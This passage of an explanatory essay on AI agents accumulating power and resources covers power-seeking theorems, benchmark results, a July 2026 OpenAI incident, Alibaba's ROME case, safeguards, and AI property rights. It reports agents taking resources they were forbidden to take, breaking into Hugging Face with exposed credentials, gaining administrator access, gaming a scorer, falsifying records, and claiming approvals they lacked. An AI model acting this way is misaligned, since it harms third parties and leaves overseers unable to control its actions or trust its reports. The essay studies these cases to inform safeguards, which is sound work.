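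power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from this state on − reward in this state)

The average covers all the rewards an observer thinks the agent might have, and γ is the weight of next round's reward relative to this round's. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that must stay in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can move to whichever of two states it prefers and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards.

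Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most assignments of rewards, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. For example, a patient agent might end up switched off, running a bookshop or running a bakery. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to these outcomes. Being switched off is best in two of them, and running one of the shops is best in the other four, so most assignments favour staying on.

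As Thorstad points out, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others; their theorems don't cover this.

### Objections to the argument

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that a thing can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help most people with most of their plans, but few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent might likewise value money without taking other people's. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that agents want resources enough to disempower humanity for them.

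He also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the single switched-off state with ten harmless ones, in each of which the agent counts sheep forever. Ten of the 12 possible final states are now harmless, so by the same reasoning most assignments of rewards favour counting sheep. If the agent would treat the ten states as one, the number of states is a poor predictor of what it will do. Even a sound count over possible rewards wouldn't show how an agent with one particular set of rewards behaves.

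Defenders can reply that developers don't know exactly what goals their training has produced, so tendencies shared by most goals still matter. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument this way. He models agents that always choose whatever has the highest expected value for their goals, and he rules out no possible goal. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options can't all be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a lease on a bakery and a stock of rare books help with different goals, and neither is better for most goals. Tarsney expects the argument to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, so it predicts little about a shop agent with $1,000.

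### How often agents take resources in tests

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most versions the rules forbade the shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down for lack of credits, and the agent could take another team's credits without approval from the finance department. In another, the agent could submit a job through an account that nobody had assigned to it.

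Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it less often if it didn't help with the task. This suggests that they took resources to finish a job, with little sign that they wanted them for later.

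When the official procedure left the cloud service 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took them from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, giving agents an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4. A reminder of the policy worked equally well, and both measures take a principal almost no effort.

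*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models manage a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks and looked for anything beyond what a task needed, including hoarded resources and unnecessary access rights. After correcting for mistakes by the AI model that judged the runs, it estimated that the rate of such behavior was between zero and about 5%, depending on the model. Even at a rate of 1%, a company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day would see 100 cases a day.

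### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model, in environments it meant to seal off from the internet. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

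The agents used other people's login details they had found exposed online, ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI noticed the problem on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials. By then, six days had passed since the last significant attack on Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the break-in. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access earlier, in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to a test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

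The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the break-in as "unauthorized resource acquisition". That fairly describes what the agents did, but METR found that their motive seems to have been mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

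OpenAI does report some behaviour that comes closer to accumulation. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked instead for access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But the group's largest projects were still attempts to fool the scorer. The incident is some evidence that agents with very different tasks can all find extra access useful, but it doesn't show a drive to accumulate for its own sake. It also resembles the blocked procedures in *Instrumental Choices*, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

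### ROME and other cases

In Alibaba's case, an agent called ROME used some of the chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer, although neither was part of any task. The team training ROME began investigating after a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred, it compared their times with the training logs and found that the agent's actions had caused them. The developers described both actions as side effects of training by trial and reward, which doesn't establish that ROME was seeking wealth.

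METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. None of these agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught them all. By contrast, in the July incident, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although all the falsifications it saw were small.

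A larger worry is a group of agents that keeps running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small deployments of this kind but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected agents to get substantially better at this within months.

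### What other safeguards catch and miss

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on assets and compute | Slow build-up through permitted purchases | Misuse of what the agent already has |
| Return of surplus | Idle cash | Value held as credits or stock |
| Expiring credentials | Stolen or forgotten access | An agent that can issue itself new credentials |
| Named owner for every account | Accounts that an agent opened on its own | An owner who never looks |
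| Customer checks by cloud providers | Rentals under invented names | Use of a genuine customer's account |
| Independent records of holdings | False or incomplete reports by the agent | Assets that no outside record covers |

The July incident shows why credentials and accounts need separate rules. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one login to the service that supplied them with software. If each run had had its own login, valid for a few hours, staff could have traced misuse to a single run, and a copied login would soon have stopped working. But in June agents had already turned ordinary access into administrator access and created a lasting user account, which would have kept working after the original login expired. A daily search for accounts without a named owner might have found it. OpenAI's staff discovered the account on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service.

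Cloud providers can make it harder for an agent to rent compute under a false name by verifying who is renting their chips and asking who is responsible for any agent that uses them. These checks would have done little in either incident, because ROME used chips that its developers had given it and the July agents broke into an environment that a genuine customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The checks would also miss a coding agent that opens a second account with its principal's stored card, unless the provider asks the principal before activating the account.

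To keep independent records, the principal gets statements directly from the bank and the cloud provider, counts the stock and compares the results with the agent's own list. If the shop agent reports only its $1,000 in cash, the provider's statement will show the $10,950 in credits. Approvals also need to be checked at their source. In *Instrumental Choices*, a Gemini agent described a transfer as approved by finance when it wasn't, and checking the finance department's own system would have exposed this. A cryptocurrency wallet that nobody knows about won't appear on any statement, so the principal also needs someone to monitor network traffic, which is how ROME's mining was discovered.

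Tomašev and colleagues suggest that if agents use a currency of their own, they could exchange it for a compute budget or a budget for real-world actions, with some human oversight of the exchange. A ceiling could apply to the exchange. For example, an agent might collect any amount of the currency but need a person's approval to convert it into more than 100 chip-hours.

### Whether an AI system can own property

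In the US and the UK, an AI system can't own property because it isn't a legal person, so the shop agent's $19,250 belongs to its principal. Courts have addressed this mostly in cases about inventions and art. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an AI system can't be an inventor under patent law because an inventor must be a person. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a machine can't be an author under copyright law, partly because copyright first belongs to the author and a machine can't hold property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

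A company can own property, and software can make its decisions. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a US limited liability company, bind it by its operating agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then leave it without any members. Critics doubt that courts would accept this. A model law that many states have adopted generally dissolves such a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern suggests that two companies could own each other so that each has a member. In the UK, every company needs at least one human director.

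Software can also control money without owning it. Whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and an agent can store a key. A human owner who signs whatever an agent proposes gives the agent much the same control. The named owner of an account should therefore be a person who understands what the agent is doing and can stop it.

### Whether AI systems should have property rights

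Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that limited rights for AI systems would protect people. They consider future systems whose goals conflict with people's. If people can switch such a system off at will and keep everything it earns, it has little to lose by resisting, and people who expect resistance have a reason to strike first. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm would let both sides gain from continued trade. The argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

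Suppose such a system could steal $10,000 once, after which nobody would deal with it, or earn $500 a month for as long as it behaves. If it may keep its earnings and is patient, honest work pays more after 20 months. If it must return all surplus to its principal, a rule that works well for an ordinary shop agent, it gains nothing from honest work and has no reason to cooperate. But the incentive from trade weakens as the system becomes more powerful. If it could steal $10 million, it would need more than 1,600 years of honest work to earn as much.

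*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people may lose influence over the economy, and then over politics, without any theft or conflict. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers and taxpayers. They depend less on people as AI does more of the work.

Property rights for AI systems could speed up their accumulation of resources. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, all wealth earns 10% a year, and the systems reinvest everything while people spend enough that their own wealth grows by only 3% a year. The systems would own half of all wealth after about 70 years. A tax or a ceiling on what each system may own would slow this growth, though a system could evade the ceiling by splitting itself into several identities. A low ceiling would also leave the system in Salib and Goldstein's argument with less to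 lose.

Banning AI ownership wouldn't remove the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If the shop agent replaces a shop assistant and returns every dollar of surplus, the $50 a day goes to the shop's owner, and the assistant still loses their wages.
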